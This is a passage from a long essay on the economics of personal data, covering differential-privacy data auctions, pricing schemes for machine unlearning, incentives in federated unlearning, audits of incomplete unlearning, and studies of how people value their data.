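If patients do not mind revealing their prices, an auction works well. Ghosh and Roth prove that an accurate count requires data from nearly everyone. With 1,000 patients, an analyst who wants to be within 50 of the right number at least two times in three must buy an ε of at least 0.005 from at least 800 of them. In the auction, the analyst buys from the patients who ask for the least and pays each of them the lowest price asked by any patient left out. As with Ruth's price list, patients have no reason to lie about their prices.

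If prices are as sensitive as the medical records, Ghosh and Roth prove that no such auction can give a useful count. The argument runs as follows:

- A useful count must come out differently when every patient has the condition and when none does. This takes a total ε, added up over all patients, of at least 0.288, whatever their valuations.
- Every patient must receive at least v × ε. If each valuation is at least $1 million, the analyst must therefore pay at least $288,000 in total.
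- The analyst sees the total payment, so the total must not reveal much about the valuations. Differential privacy allows a change in valuations to multiply the probability of a total by some factor, but not to turn zero into a positive number. Since a total below $288,000 is impossible for patients who value their privacy at $1 million, it must also be impossible for patients who hardly care.
- Valuations have no upper limit, so the same argument rules out every finite payment.

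The analyst could refuse to consider valuations above some limit. But people with higher valuations would stay out, and they may be the ones with the condition, so the count would have the bias the auction was supposed to remove. Many of Lin and Strulov-Shlain's participants refused to sell their Facebook data at any price, which suggests that such high valuations are not rare.

Nissim, Vadhan and Xiao (2014), in *Redrawing the Boundaries on Purchasing Data from Privacy-Sensitive Individuals*, show that the problem remains even if outsiders see only the final count and none of the payments. They also show that if payments are hidden and nobody lies, the analyst can ask each patient for her valuation and pay her accordingly, but this gives every patient a reason to exaggerate.

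### Buying data without asking for a price

A data buyer can avoid the problem by making fixed offers. Fleischer and Lyu (2012), in *Approximately Optimal Auctions for Selling Privacy when Costs are Correlated with Data*, use the example of a database that shows which cars have been damaged. Owners of damaged cars want more money for this information, because revealing it lowers the price they can get for the car. The data buyer publishes a contract with a different payment for each answer, such as $50 for an undamaged car and $400 for a damaged one, and each owner accepts or refuses.

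If the buyer sets the payments so that the same share of each group accepts, a refusal gives no information about the car. But the buyer must know in advance how valuations are distributed in each group, and could easily get this wrong because valuations shift with the prices people see.

*Take it or Leave it* (Ligett and Roth, 2012) describes a method that does not need that knowledge. A surveyor stops random people in the street and offers each the same sum for an answer. If too many refuse, she makes a higher offer to a new group, and she continues until almost everyone in a group accepts. Her estimate uses only the last group, so the few refusals hardly distort it. *The Price of Ignorance* (Han, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses rising offers to pay people for leaving their data in a trained model.

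In the street survey, refusing an offer can also reveal information, and the surveyor does not pay for that. If most of the people who refuse $20 have the condition, a refusal suggests that the person has it. Ligett and Roth can therefore guarantee that anyone who would be fully compensated will accept, but not that everyone is at least as well off as if the surveyor had never stopped them.

The method is also expensive. To estimate a share to within ten percentage points, the surveyor starts with 10,000 people and stops only when about 99 percent of a group accept. If as many people refused as in the Facebook experiment, she would never reach that level. More would probably accept here, because she asks for one answer to use in a protected statistic rather than a list of friends.

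Nissim and colleagues still ask people for their prices, but they assume that people worry about revealing a price only because it might reveal whether they have the condition, and that people with the condition value their privacy at least as much as people without it. They then count anyone whose price is above a threshold as not having the condition, whatever her record shows. This protects her completely, because the result is the same as if she did not have it.

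This makes the count less accurate. With a budget of $10,000, 1,000 patients and an ε of 0.1, the threshold is a valuation of $50, or a loss of $5. If 150 patients are above it, the count can be too low by as many as 150, in addition to the random noise. The error will often be close to that maximum, because the patients who ask for the most are the most likely to have the condition.

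## Two schemes for machine unlearning: charging for withdrawal and paying for retention

When people want their data back from a firm that has already trained a model on it, deleting the files does not remove what the model learned from them. Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if certain data had not been in its training set. The surest method is to retrain the model without that data, which takes time and usually makes the model less accurate. The firm can try to make up for the lost time and accuracy by charging people for each item they withdraw, or try to avoid the loss by paying them to leave their data in.

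### Charging for withdrawal

In *The Price of Forgetting*, Cui and Cheung propose charging users who withdraw their data, and they call a withdrawal a "redemption". They argue that privacy law is unfair to firms, since a firm has to pay for the unlearning and ends up with a worse model.

The firm announces a single price b per item, and each user decides how many of her d items to withdraw. A user who withdraws x items gains

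λ ln(x + 1) − bx

where λ, the privacy parameter, stands for how strongly she values getting data back. The logarithm makes each further item worth less to her than the one before. With a λ of 15, the first item is worth 10.4, the second 6.1 and the tenth only 1.4. She stops when the next item would be worth less than its price, which happens at

x = λ/b − 1

except that x cannot fall below 0 or rise above d. She withdraws nothing if b is above λ, and everything if b is below λ/(d + 1). The table shows what Ruth would do if she had ten items in the model and a λ of 15.

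| Price per item | Items withdrawn | Ruth pays | Her gain after paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (free erasure) | 10 | 0 | 36.0 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 26.0 |
| 2 | 6.5 | 13 | 17.2 |
| 3 | 4 | 12 | 12.1 |
| 5 | 2 | 10 | 6.5 |
| 15 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Any price above zero leaves her worse off than free erasure, which European and Californian law already give her in most cases.

To find out how withdrawals affect the firm, Cui and Cheung trained small neural networks on three standard datasets: handwritten digits, small photographs and census records. They withdrew from 0 to 100 percent of the data in steps of ten percentage points, and at each step measured the loss of accuracy and the time that unlearning took. They tried two methods, retraining from scratch and a faster one that divides the data into parts and retrains only on those that contained withdrawn items.

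Accuracy fell slowly at first and then faster and faster, so they fitted an exponential curve. Retraining time fell in a straight line, because less data remained to train on. The faster method still had to redo nearly everything, since even a withdrawal of 1 percent touches almost every part. If users withdraw s items out of a total of D, the firm's cost is

α(A₁e^(A₂s) − A₃) + βT₀(D − s)

where A₁, A₂, A₃ and T₀ come from the fitted curves, and α and β convert accuracy and time into the same units as the users' gains. If nobody withdraws anything, the time cost is zero. One withdrawn item is enough to trigger a full round of retraining.

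The firm chooses b to maximise its income from withdrawals minus this cost. Cui and Cheung tested the scheme on 6,000 simulated users, each with ten images of digits. They drew each user's λ evenly from 0.5 to 30. If the firm cared only about income, the best price under their formulas would be 2.5, and the average user would withdraw about half her images. Because withdrawals also damage the model, the firm charges more.

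The paper compares the charge with free erasure and with a ban on withdrawal. Only the charge earned the firm a profit. Free erasure caused the firm heavy losses, and once more than about 30 percent of users knew they could withdraw, it produced much smaller combined gains for the firm and users than the charge did.

Charging for withdrawal was bound to be at least as profitable as erasing data for free or forbidding withdrawal. Free erasure is the same as a price of zero, and forbidding withdrawal is the same as a price nobody would pay, so a firm that can choose any price can always choose one of those. The result for firm and users together is a real finding, but it depends on α, which determines how much privacy a point of accuracy is worth. Cui and Cheung set α at 3,000 and justify that value only as realistic, citing two papers on image recognition.

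The simulation also makes free erasure look worse than it would be in practice, because every informed user in it withdraws everything. About one in seven 23andMe customers asked for deletion, even after the company filed for bankruptcy.

### Paying for retention

In *Quotation-Based Data Retention Mechanism for Data Privacy in LLM-Empowered Network Services*, Han, Feng and colleagues (2025) start from the user's right to withdraw her data for free, and have the firm pay her to leave it in. Their example is a mobile network operator that trains a large language model on customers' movements and app use to predict traffic and spot faults. They use Cui and Cheung's formulas for the user's gain and the firm's cost.

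The firm does not have to work out the right price in advance. It starts low and goes up in small steps:

1. The firm announces a price for each item left in the model.
2. Each user says how many items she will leave in at that price.
3. The firm pays for those items, unless users offer more than it wants.
4. If the firm still wants more data, it raises the price and asks again.

The table follows three users with 6,000 items each. A user starts to sell when the price passes λ/(d + 1), so those who value privacy least sell first.

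| Round | Price per item | Left in by a user with λ = 6 | λ = 15 | λ = 27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.002 | 3,001 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.003 | 4,001 | 1,001 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.004 | 4,501 | 2,251 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.005 | 4,801 | 3,001 | 601 |
| 6 | 0.006 | 5,001 | 3,501 | 1,501 |

The firm pays for each batch at that round's price, so the user with a λ of 6 receives 13.7 for her 5,001 items. She would have received 30 at a single price of 0.006 per item.

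The firm doesn't need to know λ because each side compares the price with something it already knows. A user compares it with how much she minds leaving one more item in, and the firm compares it with the unlearning cost that one more item would save. That saving shrinks as the firm keeps more data, while the price rises, and the firm stops when the two meet. At that point, the last item it bought saves it about as much as the owner minds leaving it in, which makes the combined gain as large as possible. In the main test, with ten users, the formulas give a stopping price of about 0.009, reached in nine rounds.

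In the last round, users may offer more data than the firm wants to buy. Han and colleagues tried buying from the largest sellers first, from the smallest first, from everyone in proportion, and in random order, and the combined gain differed by less than 2 percent. After the last round, the firm keeps announcing prices without buying, to see whether all users would leave all their data in. If they would, the firm could skip retraining, which might justify a higher price.

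The firm can work out a person's λ, although it does not need it. Someone who withdraws 4,999 items at a price of 0.003 must have a λ of 0.003 × 5,000 = 15. The firm has to know how much each person sold in order to pay them, so it can do this calculation for anyone who sells some of their data and withdraws the rest. Ghosh and Roth's cancer patient, whose asking price gave away her diagnosis, would have the same problem here.

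The procedure also gives users a reason to wait. With Ruth's price list, a random draw set the price, so holding out could not raise it. Here a user who refuses to sell in round two can sell the same items for three times as much in round six, provided the firm has not stopped by then. Han and colleagues prove in the 2026 version that users who knew the schedule and could see everyone's sales would each sell in only one round. The practical scheme assumes that users see only the current price and their own past sales, and sell early for fear that the offers will end. Han and colleagues acknowledge that if a firm repeated the procedure, its users would learn where the price usually stops.

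### How close it comes to the best possible outcome

The 2026 version compares the scheme with a benchmark in which the firm knows every user's preferences and sets a personal price for each. The score is the value of the withdrawn data to users plus what the firm saves compared with the case where everyone withdraws everything. Payments between the firm and its users cancel out.

When users offered less data than the firm wanted, the scheme reached at least 99 percent of the benchmark's score over 5,000 simulations. In the main version, where users also care about the model's accuracy, the scheme scored 1,977 and the benchmark 1,968. The benchmark represents a firm that knows everything, which no scheme should be able to beat, so its score only approximates the best possible outcome. The formulas still support the result, because they put the highest possible score at about 1,990 when users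 don't care about accuracy, and the scheme scored 1,988 in that case.

Knowing λ matters little in this test. When Han and colleagues gave the benchmark firm estimates of λ so noisy that many had the wrong sign, its score fell by only 8 percent. This is partly because the score starts high, at about 950 when nobody withdraws anything.

Han and colleagues tested the scheme with a higher weight on accuracy and much more expensive retraining, so that the firm wanted only about 80 percent of the data and users offered more. The scheme reached only 61 percent of the benchmark, 4,604 against 7,581. Han and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the single price, which gives the firm no way to favour the users who mind least.

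That can explain only part of the gap. It affects which users keep their privacy, and if all ten users withdrew everything, their privacy would be worth about 1,330 in total. The gap is 2,977, so more than half of it must come from the firm's costs. Retraining on nearly all the data costs close to 3,000 in this test. A firm that keeps 80 percent of the data would pay most of that, while a firm that kept everything would pay none of it. By the same formulas, forbidding withdrawal would score about 6,400, well above the scheme. The rising price therefore seems to work badly when retraining is expensive and its cost hardly depends on how much data people withdraw, as may well be true of a large language model.

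Han and colleagues say short supply is typical in unlearning, but neither version includes an experiment with a language model. The cost figures are based on Cui and Cheung's test on handwritten digits.

### Which way the money goes

In Cui and Cheung's scheme, users pay the firm to withdraw their data. Cui and Cheung rule out a price below zero, since the firm would then pay people to withdraw. Both papers by Han and colleagues instead describe the scheme as a purchase, in which the firm sets a price and each user decides how much data to sell.

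The mistake is easy to make because the formulas predict the same withdrawals under both schemes. Withdrawing one more item costs a person 3 whether she pays 3 for each item she withdraws or receives 3 for each item she leaves in. With a λ of 15, she withdraws four items out of ten in either case. But she ends with a gain of 12.1 if she pays 12 for those four, and 42.1 if she receives 18 for the other six. The models assume that willingness to accept (WTA) equals willingness to pay (WTP), so they cannot account for the gift card result, where the starting position decided the choice of about two women in five.

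The direction of payment still matters in the models, because a firm that charges will choose a different price from a firm that pays. The table applies the formulas to Han and colleagues' ten users, leaving out the concern for accuracy and spreading λ evenly from 0.5 to 30. The last column gives the scores Han and colleagues report.

| Rule | Data withdrawn | Users' gain after payments | Score from the formulas | Reported score |
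|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody may withdraw | 0% | 0 | 960 | about 950 |
| Firm charges its most profitable price | 1% | 490 | 1,580 | |
| Erasure is free | 100% | 1,330 | 1,330 | 1,329 |
| Firm pays its most profitable single price | 45% | 1,420 | 1,960 | 1,520 |
| Firm pays rising prices | 31% | 1,350 | 1,990 | 1,988 |

A firm that charges for withdrawal ends up with almost no withdrawals. At a price of b per item, someone who withdraws λ/b − 1 items pays λ − b in total, which hardly changes as the price rises, as long as b is small compared with λ. The firm can therefore raise the price far above its costs, which protects its model by reducing withdrawals, and lose almost no income. Its best price is 0.27 per item, about 50 times what a firm that pays for retention would offer.

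The formulas match the reported scores except for the single price. Han and colleagues report 1,520 for Cui and Cheung's scheme, which they describe as a purchase, but that figure is closer to what a charge would produce. Comparing against it seems to overstate the advantage of raising the price in steps. A firm that bought at its best single price would score within 2 percent of what it would with the rising price. The steps mainly help the firm, which gets about a quarter more data for slightly less money, as the 2025 paper also finds when it compares the two sides' gains.

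Who pays also affects whether the firm wants its users to know they can withdraw their data. Cui and Cheung find that when users pay to withdraw, the firm's profit grows with the share who know they can. This is because every informed user is a potential customer. They advise policymakers to inform more people. If the firm instead pays users to leave their data in, it has to compensate every informed user, while the uninformed leave theirs in for free.

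### Paying users to stay in federated learning

In federated learning, each user's device trains the model on her own data and sends only the results to a central server. Those results can still reveal something about the data, and users may want their influence on the model removed. Removing one user's influence requires extra training on the remaining users' devices.

*Incentivized Federated Learning and Unlearning* (Ding, Sun and colleagues, 2023) models this as a game in four stages. First, the firm offers contracts, each with an amount of data to train on and a reward. Users then choose a contract and train the model. Afterwards, each user learns how poorly the shared model fits her data, which indicates how unusual the data is and so how much privacy she has lost. She uses this to decide whether to withdraw. Finally, the firm decides whom to pay to stay among those who want to leave.

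Anyone who withdraws must return their whole reward. European consent rules probably forbid this condition, but without it, everyone could join, collect the money and withdraw.

Suppose Ruth earned a reward of 50 and then found that her loss of privacy was worth 60. If she stays, she must also help to unlearn other people's data, which would cost her 10. Staying would therefore leave her 20 worse off than returning the reward and leaving. If the firm wants to keep her, it offers her exactly 20, which makes her no better off than if she had left. Ding, Sun and colleagues point out in *Incentive Mechanism Design for Federated Learning and Unlearning* that more generous payments would tempt people to ask to leave just to collect them.

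The firm wants to keep the people who contribute most to the model's accuracy. It is harder to decide whether to keep people with unusual data, because they lose more privacy and so cost more to retain, but the model would need more unlearning if they left.

In a simulation with 5,000 users, this scheme cut the firm's costs by up to 11.59 percent compared with offering no retention payments, and by about 53.91 percent compared with planning those payments separately from the original rewards. The figures imply that separately planned retention payments cost the firm more than offering none. The savings come partly at the users' expense.

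These figures are weak evidence about real systems. The simulation used no real users or data, and Ding and colleagues drew each person's contribution at random. Only about 0.3 percent of the simulated users, around 15 people, wanted to leave, so the 11.59 percent figure depends on the value of a handful of them.

The longer paper also asks whether a firm should allow withdrawal at all. Users who cannot leave fear more for their privacy and want a higher reward for joining. Ding and colleagues assume that this fear is eight times as costly to users when they cannot leave. The firm can then save money by allowing withdrawal, so the right to delete can benefit the firm as well as the user. Users may prefer a ban on withdrawal, because the firm cannot tell who minds most and so pays many of them more than they need.

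In *Distribution-Aware Compensation Design for Sustainable Data Rights in Machine Learning*, Shao, Lin and Luo (2024) analyse another scheme, in which a coordinator pays the people who remain for their extra work and pays nothing to those who withdraw. In their model, a participant whose data is unlike everyone else's needs a smaller payment, because the updated model would serve her badly if she did not help to train it.

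### Where λ comes from

Cui and Cheung cite no survey or experiment for their range of 0.5 to 30, which Han and colleagues reuse. Han and colleagues also tried distributions with two peaks or a few very high values, and the rising price still did about as well as the benchmark. But the size of λ determines how much data people withdraw and whether the firm can afford to stop them.

The range also means something different in the two papers. Cui and Cheung's users have ten images each, and someone with a λ of 15 would value getting all of them back at 36. Han and colleagues' users have 6,000 records each, and the same person would value getting all of those back at 130. Neither figure is in a currency, so we can't tell from the range whether a user would want $5 or $500.

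### Withdrawing items at random

Cui and Cheung assume that a user who withdraws some of her data withdraws a random selection, which does not fit well with a gain that is largest for the first item. The first item would be worth most if she could pick the most embarrassing one. If the firm removes items at random, removing the first few probably helps her very little, because the rest still reveal much the same things about her, as Tom's log did about Ruth.

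Han and colleagues' own accuracy measurements also support this. With their fitted values, removing the first tenth of all the data lowers the model's accuracy by about 2 percentage points, and removing the last tenth lowers it by about 13. If a user's privacy improved in the same pattern, she would usually want to withdraw either everything or nothing, and the formula x = λ/b − 1 would no longer describe her choice. Raising the price in small steps would then be much less effective, since she would not sell a little more each time.

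Assuming that people withdraw at random also makes the firm's losses look more predictable than they are. If the people who leave resemble each other, the model may lose most of its information about people like them, even if its average accuracy hardly changes.

### Unlearning that nobody can see

Under either scheme, a user has to believe that the firm unlearns what she withdraws. Lin, Ding and colleagues (2026) point out in *Governing AI Forgetting* that earlier work on pricing and incentives assumes this. Users cannot inspect the model, and the firm has a reason to do as little as possible, since thorough unlearning makes the model worse. They mention the photo app Everalbum and the face-recognition company Clearview AI, which kept people's data after requests to delete it.

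An inspector can look for the file in a database and be certain of the answer. With a trained model, she can only run statistical tests. Lin and colleagues measure how incomplete the unlearning is with a number ε, which limits how far the model may differ from one that never saw the data, much as in differential privacy. An ε of zero means the two are indistinguishable. If the inspector runs m independent tests, each as powerful as theory allows, her chance of catching the firm is

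1 − e^(−mε)

so the more carelessly a firm unlearns, the easier it is to catch. In the table, a test costs 1 and the fine is 20, as in some of their simulations, and the inspector runs as many tests as the expected fines justify.

| How incomplete the unlearning is (ε) | Tests worth running | Chance of catching the firm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 or less | 0 | 0% |
| 0.1 | 6.9 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 6.9 | 75% |
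| 1 | 3.0 | 95% |

An inspector who has to cover her costs therefore ignores small failures. An ε of 0.1 is also the standard that Lin and colleagues' regulator imposes on firms it has caught. A firm that already met that standard would still fail half of the inspections.

The firm in turn weighs the fine against the accuracy it would lose by unlearning. Lin and colleagues show that it unlearns less thoroughly as people withdraw more data. This makes failures easier to spot, so the inspector can run fewer tests when the fine is high and there are many withdrawals. Each further increase in the fine helps less. They also find that the inspector gets more for its money if it announces how many tests it will run than if it keeps the number secret, though the announcement may lead the firm to unlearn less.

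They used a simple classifier trained on 1,000 images of digits to check the link between thorough unlearning and accuracy, so the numbers are only illustrative. Fines are also rare in practice. Lin and colleagues report that 1.3 percent of investigations by European data protection authorities between 2018 and 2023 led to one.

When users doubt that a firm will honour withdrawals, it earns less if it charges for withdrawal, but keeps more data at the same price if it pays for retention. Suppose Ruth, with her ten items and a λ of 15, thinks there is only an even chance that the firm will unlearn what she withdraws. Withdrawal is then worth half as much to her. If the firm charges 3 per item, she withdraws 1.5 items instead of 4, and the firm loses most of its income from her. If the firm pays 3 per item, she leaves in 8.5 items instead of 6. A firm that pays for retention therefore has little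 reason to prove that it honours withdrawals.

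## What the measured valuations imply for a compensation scheme

To run either unlearning scheme, a firm has to know how strongly people want their data removed. Cui and Cheung assumed an answer, and Han and colleagues reused it. The experiments, surveys and deletion campaigns come closest to testing that assumption.

### The cases side by side

| Case | Who held the right at the start | What was at issue | Stakes | Typical result | What moved it |
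|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gift cards in the mall | Shopper or researchers, depending on the card | Link between name and purchases | Real | 52% refused $2 for it, 10% gave up $2 for it | Which card she was given |
| Survey on monthly payments | Respondent or companies, depending on the question | Data in general | Hypothetical | Would pay $5, would demand $80 | Direction of payment |
| German newspaper | Publisher, in effect | Tracking | Real | 1% paid about €4.25 a month | Whether refusing was free |
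| Single Facebook items and survey answers | User | A copy | Real for a few | $54 per item on average, with answers capped at $100 | Suggested prices, default |
| Whole Facebook profile | User | A copy | Real for a few | $750 (median) | Reading a figure of $400 |
| Smartwatch survey | Participant | Nine answers | Real chance of a gift card | $10.34 for all nine | Being paid at all, what the answers revealed |
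| Amazon histories | Customer | Five years of purchases | Real | Four in five accepted $0.50 or less | Bonus, seeing the data first |
| 23andMe | Customer | Deletion | Real | One in seven or eight asked | Probably news of the bankruptcy |
| California's deletion platform | Resident | Deletion | Real | 1.7% asked | Probably awareness, effort and trust |

In a retention payment, a firm that already has a user's data offers her money not to use her right to take it back. None of these cases fits that description fully. 23andMe's customers and California's residents had the right to take their data back, but no one offered them money to leave it. The Facebook users were offered money by a buyer who did not yet have their data. Lin's smartwatch experiment comes closest, because participants had already given their answers to a researcher, though a different firm wanted to use them.

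The valuations therefore apply to the unlearning schemes only by analogy. The analogy is still useful for finding out which assumptions matter.

### One user, charged and paid

Suppose Nina has ten items in a trained model and a λ of 12. If the firm charges her 2 for each item she withdraws, Cui and Cheung's formula gives 12/2 − 1 = 5 withdrawals, and she pays 10. If the firm instead pays her 2 for each item she leaves in, she still withdraws five and receives 10 for the other five. Under this model, the direction of payment doesn't change how many items she withdraws.

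The gift card results suggest that it might. If Nina's λ is 12 when the firm charges her and 5.5 times as high when the firm pays her, her λ as a seller is 66. By the formula, she would then like to withdraw 32 items at 2 per item, so she withdraws all ten that she has. To keep five items in the model, the firm must pay 11 for each, or 55 in total instead of 10.

| Payment per item | Items left in if λ = 12 | Firm pays | Items left in if λ = 66 | Firm pays |
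|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 9 | 54 | 0 | 0 |
| 11 | 9.9 | 109 | 5 | 55 |
| 22 | 10 | 220 | 8 | 176 |

The multiplier comes from research on gift cards, and nobody has measured one for data in a trained model. Even for gift cards, it could be anywhere from about 2.4 to 12, so the firm would pay between about 24 and 120 to keep Nina's five items.

The more robust result is that even a small gap defeats the original offer. At 2 per item, Nina leaves nothing in once her λ reaches 22, a multiplier of only 1.83. The hypothetical gift-card experiments, which produced the smallest gaps, gave ratios of 1.4 to 1.8.

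It is also unclear whether the 12 describes Nina as a seller or as a buyer. If it describes her as a seller, her λ as a buyer is about 2.2, and at a charge of 2 she withdraws a tenth of one item. The firm would then keep its model almost intact and collect almost nothing from her.

The gap also changes the outcome for the firm. If every λ is multiplied by 5.5, the formulas for Han and colleagues' ten users give a stopping price of about 0.019 per record instead of 0.009, and the firm keeps about a third of the data instead of 69 percent. Using the same multiplier for everyone is crude, though, because the mall results suggest that more than half of the women would have made the same choice with either card. A real population would probably include many people with no gap and some with a very large one.

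### Paying people who would have stayed anyway

Both schemes also assume that users who know their rights will use them whenever it is worthwhile by the formula. Most 23andMe customers did not delete their data, even though deletion was free.

Suppose 100 users are like Nina, with a λ of 12 and no gap between buying and selling, and 15 of them would ask for deletion if no money were offered. The firm then keeps 850 of their 1,000 items and pays nothing. Suppose it instead offers everyone 2 per item, and the offer prompts all 100 to work out what they want. Each leaves in five items, so the firm pays 1,000 and keeps 500 items. To keep 850, it would have to pay 4.80 per item, or 4,080 in total. If some people ignored the offer, the firm would lose fewer items.

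The firm could wait and pay only those who ask to leave, as Ding and colleagues propose. Offering 2 per item to the 15 would cost 150 and keep 75 items. But once people learned that asking for deletion brought an offer, more of them would ask. The firm would also pay nothing to people who were equally reluctant but never got round to asking.

### People who would never sell

Every user in the simulations would accept some payment to leave their data in. The λ values are spread evenly from 0.5 to 30, so the most reluctant user minds only about twice as much as the average one. With ten items, she would leave half of them in for 5 each. In the experiment by Lin and Strulov-Shlain, by contrast, 20 percent of the prices for single items were above $100, and some people refused every price. Prices for a whole profile were often in the thousands of dollars.

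When some users refuse to sell their data at any price, the firm has to pay the others more per item. To keep 500 items from 100 users like Nina, it pays 2 per item. If 20 of them refuse, the firm needs 6.25 items from each of the other 80, who will leave in that many only at 2.53 per item. The firm then pays about a quarter more for the same amount of data, and it cannot keep more than 800 items however much it offers.

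A single refuser also forces the firm to retrain, because in the scheme by Han and colleagues the firm avoids retraining only if every user leaves in all their data. If one person in five refuses, the chance that a group of ten contains no refuser is about 11 percent, and in a group of 100 it is practically zero.

The evidence favours offering people a modest, capped payment to leave their data in, and free erasure if they decline. Alizadeh and Gilardi found that being paid mattered more to people than the amount. However much the firm pays, it still has to retrain its model when people withdraw their data. It can spread the cost of retraining by handling withdrawals in batches, but people then wait longer for erasure, which European law requires without undue delay.

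A firm could also reduce refusals by promising not to resell the data, since the prospect of resale deterred many people from sharing in *Secondary Market Monetization and Willingness to Share Personal Data*. The firm would lose its resale income, and the promise would work only if people believed it.

### The default and the opening price

In the models, λ is fixed for each person, but in Lin and Strulov-Shlain's Facebook experiment, the lower range of suggested prices reduced valuations by about 31 percent.

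If a low opening price had the same effect on Nina when she sells her data, her λ would fall from 66 to about 46, and the firm could keep five of her items for 38 instead of 55. A scheme with a rising price always opens with its lowest offer. In Han and colleagues' simulation, the first offer is a ninth of the last, and every user sees it before any better one. Smaller price steps give better results in their sensitivity tests, but the simulated users do not take the opening offer as a hint about what data is worth.

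The firm would also lose some sellers if it opened with a low price, because more people refused to sell at any price when they saw the low range.

A better procedure is to test several prices on separate random groups, so that nobody sees a lower offer first, and then offer everyone a single price on a page with no answer preselected. Ligett and Roth's street survey similarly makes each higher offer to new people, which also removes the reason to wait for a better offer.

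Valuations were 11.8 percent higher when no answer was preselected than when "yes" was, so a firm has to pay more for data if it uses a neutral page. By Han and colleagues' figures, it also gets about a fifth less data with a single price than with a rising one. A firm has little reason to accept either disadvantage voluntarily unless it cares who is in the sample.

Whom the page influences might matter to a compensation scheme. The people it moved most were younger, poorer and less educated, and more likely to click on adverts. Lin and Strulov-Shlain find that a firm able to choose a page for each person would reduce bias almost twice as much for each percent of data it gave up. The firm would have to use what it knows about people to decide how to ask them for more data, which people who want their data back are unlikely to welcome.

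### Who leaves the model

Cui and Cheung assume that withdrawals are random, which hides how unequal the items are. *Beyond Uniform Deletion* (He, Yang and Chang, 2025) shows this with a simple classifier trained on 35 examples. A handful of the examples improved the model, a couple made it worse, and most made almost no difference. A firm that paid the same for every item would mostly be paying for items that barely affect its model.

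He and colleagues propose weighting the unlearning by how much each item contributes. The method fully removes the influence of harmful items but scales down the correction for helpful ones. The resulting models performed better than models retrained without the deleted data, and the method formally limits how far the two can differ. This is a mixed result for the person who left, because a model that does better than one that never saw her data may still be benefiting from it, and the method corrects least for the items the firm most wants to keep.

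It is safer to unlearn the data of everyone who withdraws equally and adjust the weights of those who remain. Suppose a mobile operator trained a model on 100 people who work days and 100 who work nights, and 10 day workers and 70 night workers withdraw. The operator can give the remaining 30 night workers more weight so that the model's predictions still reflect both groups. The 120 people left are then about as informative as 90 people split evenly between the groups. Lin found that two ways of correcting her data for selective sharing could each reduce the bias in conclusions about customers.

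To reweight the data of those who stayed, the operator must know how many people of each kind have left. It can keep the counts and delete the records, but a count of one or two may still identify someone. Reweighting also fails for people who resemble nobody who stayed. The operator could offer those people more to stay, but a payment based on how unusual someone is would reveal that she is unusual, both to her and to anyone else who sees it.

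### Losses to other people

A retention payment compensates a person for what she loses by leaving her own data in, given what everyone else does. If the mapping company pays Ruth and Tom this way, each receives $2.22 and loses $6.27.

Paying 23andMe's customers would not have compensated everyone who loses, because some of those people are not users. Stanford Law School's *Why AI Cannot Forget Genomic Data* (2026) argues that AI turns genetic privacy into a problem of continuing prediction about people and their relatives, who may not have known or consented. Nielsen (2024), in *Taboo and Technology*, cites research showing that existing genetic registries are enough to identify most Americans of European descent, even those who never took a test.

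Withdrawals also make things worse for others, because everyone who stays uses a worse model. Han and colleagues include this loss in their later version, and it is small. The combined score falls from 1,988 to 1,977. The users who care most about accuracy leave in 73 percent of their data, no more than the 75 percent left in by those who care least. They would like a better model but would rather somebody else supplied the data. Han and colleagues do not model the harm from predictions about other people.

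In theory, the remedy is a joint offer. The company would ask Ruth and Tom together and pay them for the difference between its having both logs and having neither, which comes to $12.54 instead of $4.44. A joint offer also helps in the opposite case, where people gain from pooling their data. In Bergemann and colleagues' model of a shared mistake, consumers would need no payment if the buyer asked them together.

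Only models support this option, which could be very expensive. In the model used for Ruth and Tom, the company would pay a group of 100 about $11 in total through separate offers and about $900 through a joint one. Many firms would then keep much less data, which is the right result if the data is worth less to them than the group loses when they keep it. Someone would also have to decide who belongs to the group and what happens to members who disagree with the majority. For genetic data, the group includes cousins the company has no record of.

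### When people reject the idea of a price

Some people may refuse because they think nobody should sell personal data. In *Measuring Lay Reactions to Personal Data Markets* (Nielsen, 2021), 295 American adults read about a website owner whom a data broker has asked to sell his users' data. They could suggest a price or say that the sale should not take place. In every version of the story, more than 40 percent refused to name a price. When participants could click to see the going rate of one cent per user, over 85 percent looked, and 40 percent of those who looked still refused. Offering to share the proceeds with the users made no difference.

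The 2024 study added a comparison with an ordinary good. John could sell either his users' data or some spare paper, at a market price of $5 or $25.

| What John could sell | Refused to name a price at $5 | Refused to name a price at $25 |
|---|---|---|
| Users' data | 42.5% | 37.0% |
| Unused paper | 7.9% | 8.1% |

In a second experiment, with 716 adults, John was sometimes a user selling his own data, and people were then more likely to say that he should refuse. Offering movie vouchers instead of money did not make people more accepting either. Nielsen concludes that selling data is taboo, much as selling a gift from a friend can be, and that people who name a high price may be expressing disapproval, not describing a deal they would accept.

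If that is right, a retention payment cannot compensate these people, because the offer itself is part of what they object to. It would also be a mistake to use their answers to estimate λ, because even a very large λ describes someone who would sell for enough money.

The size of the group is much less certain. Nielsen argues that economic objections should weaken as the price rises, and that these objections did not. But each version of the story had only about 180 readers, so the 5.5-point drop between $5 and $25 has a margin of error of about ten points. The test that found the two rates equivalent could rule out only differences larger than about 24 points. Some of the refusers may have had a price above $25.

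Participants were also judging what John should do, so they gave up nothing by being strict. Yet they had themselves joined a panel that pays people for personal information. People can disapprove of a trade and still make it. Far fewer refused when they had a chance of being paid for their own data. Only 3.7 percent of people in the Facebook experiment would not sell any data, and four in five Amazon customers handed over their histories.

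A scheme that leaves erasure free and makes its offer only once partly meets the objection, because people who find the offer distasteful can ignore it and keep their right to erasure. It does not help people who think nobody should sell their data. Nielsen describes two policies governments could adopt. They could make people more used to treating data as an asset, for example by requiring firms to tell them what it is worth. Or they could support the taboo by requiring people to opt in and making that difficult. The first policy might weaken the habit of protecting data for other people's sake, and the second would keep out people who would welcome the money.

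Firms might prefer to offer a discount or a better service instead of cash, but experiments by Geoff Tomaino, Klaus Wertenbroch and Daniel Walters suggest that companies paying for data with "free" goods may be compensating people too little. The Marketing Science Institute's *The Price of Privacy May Depend on the Method of Payment* (2021) summarises the experiments.

### Whether payments draw in the poor

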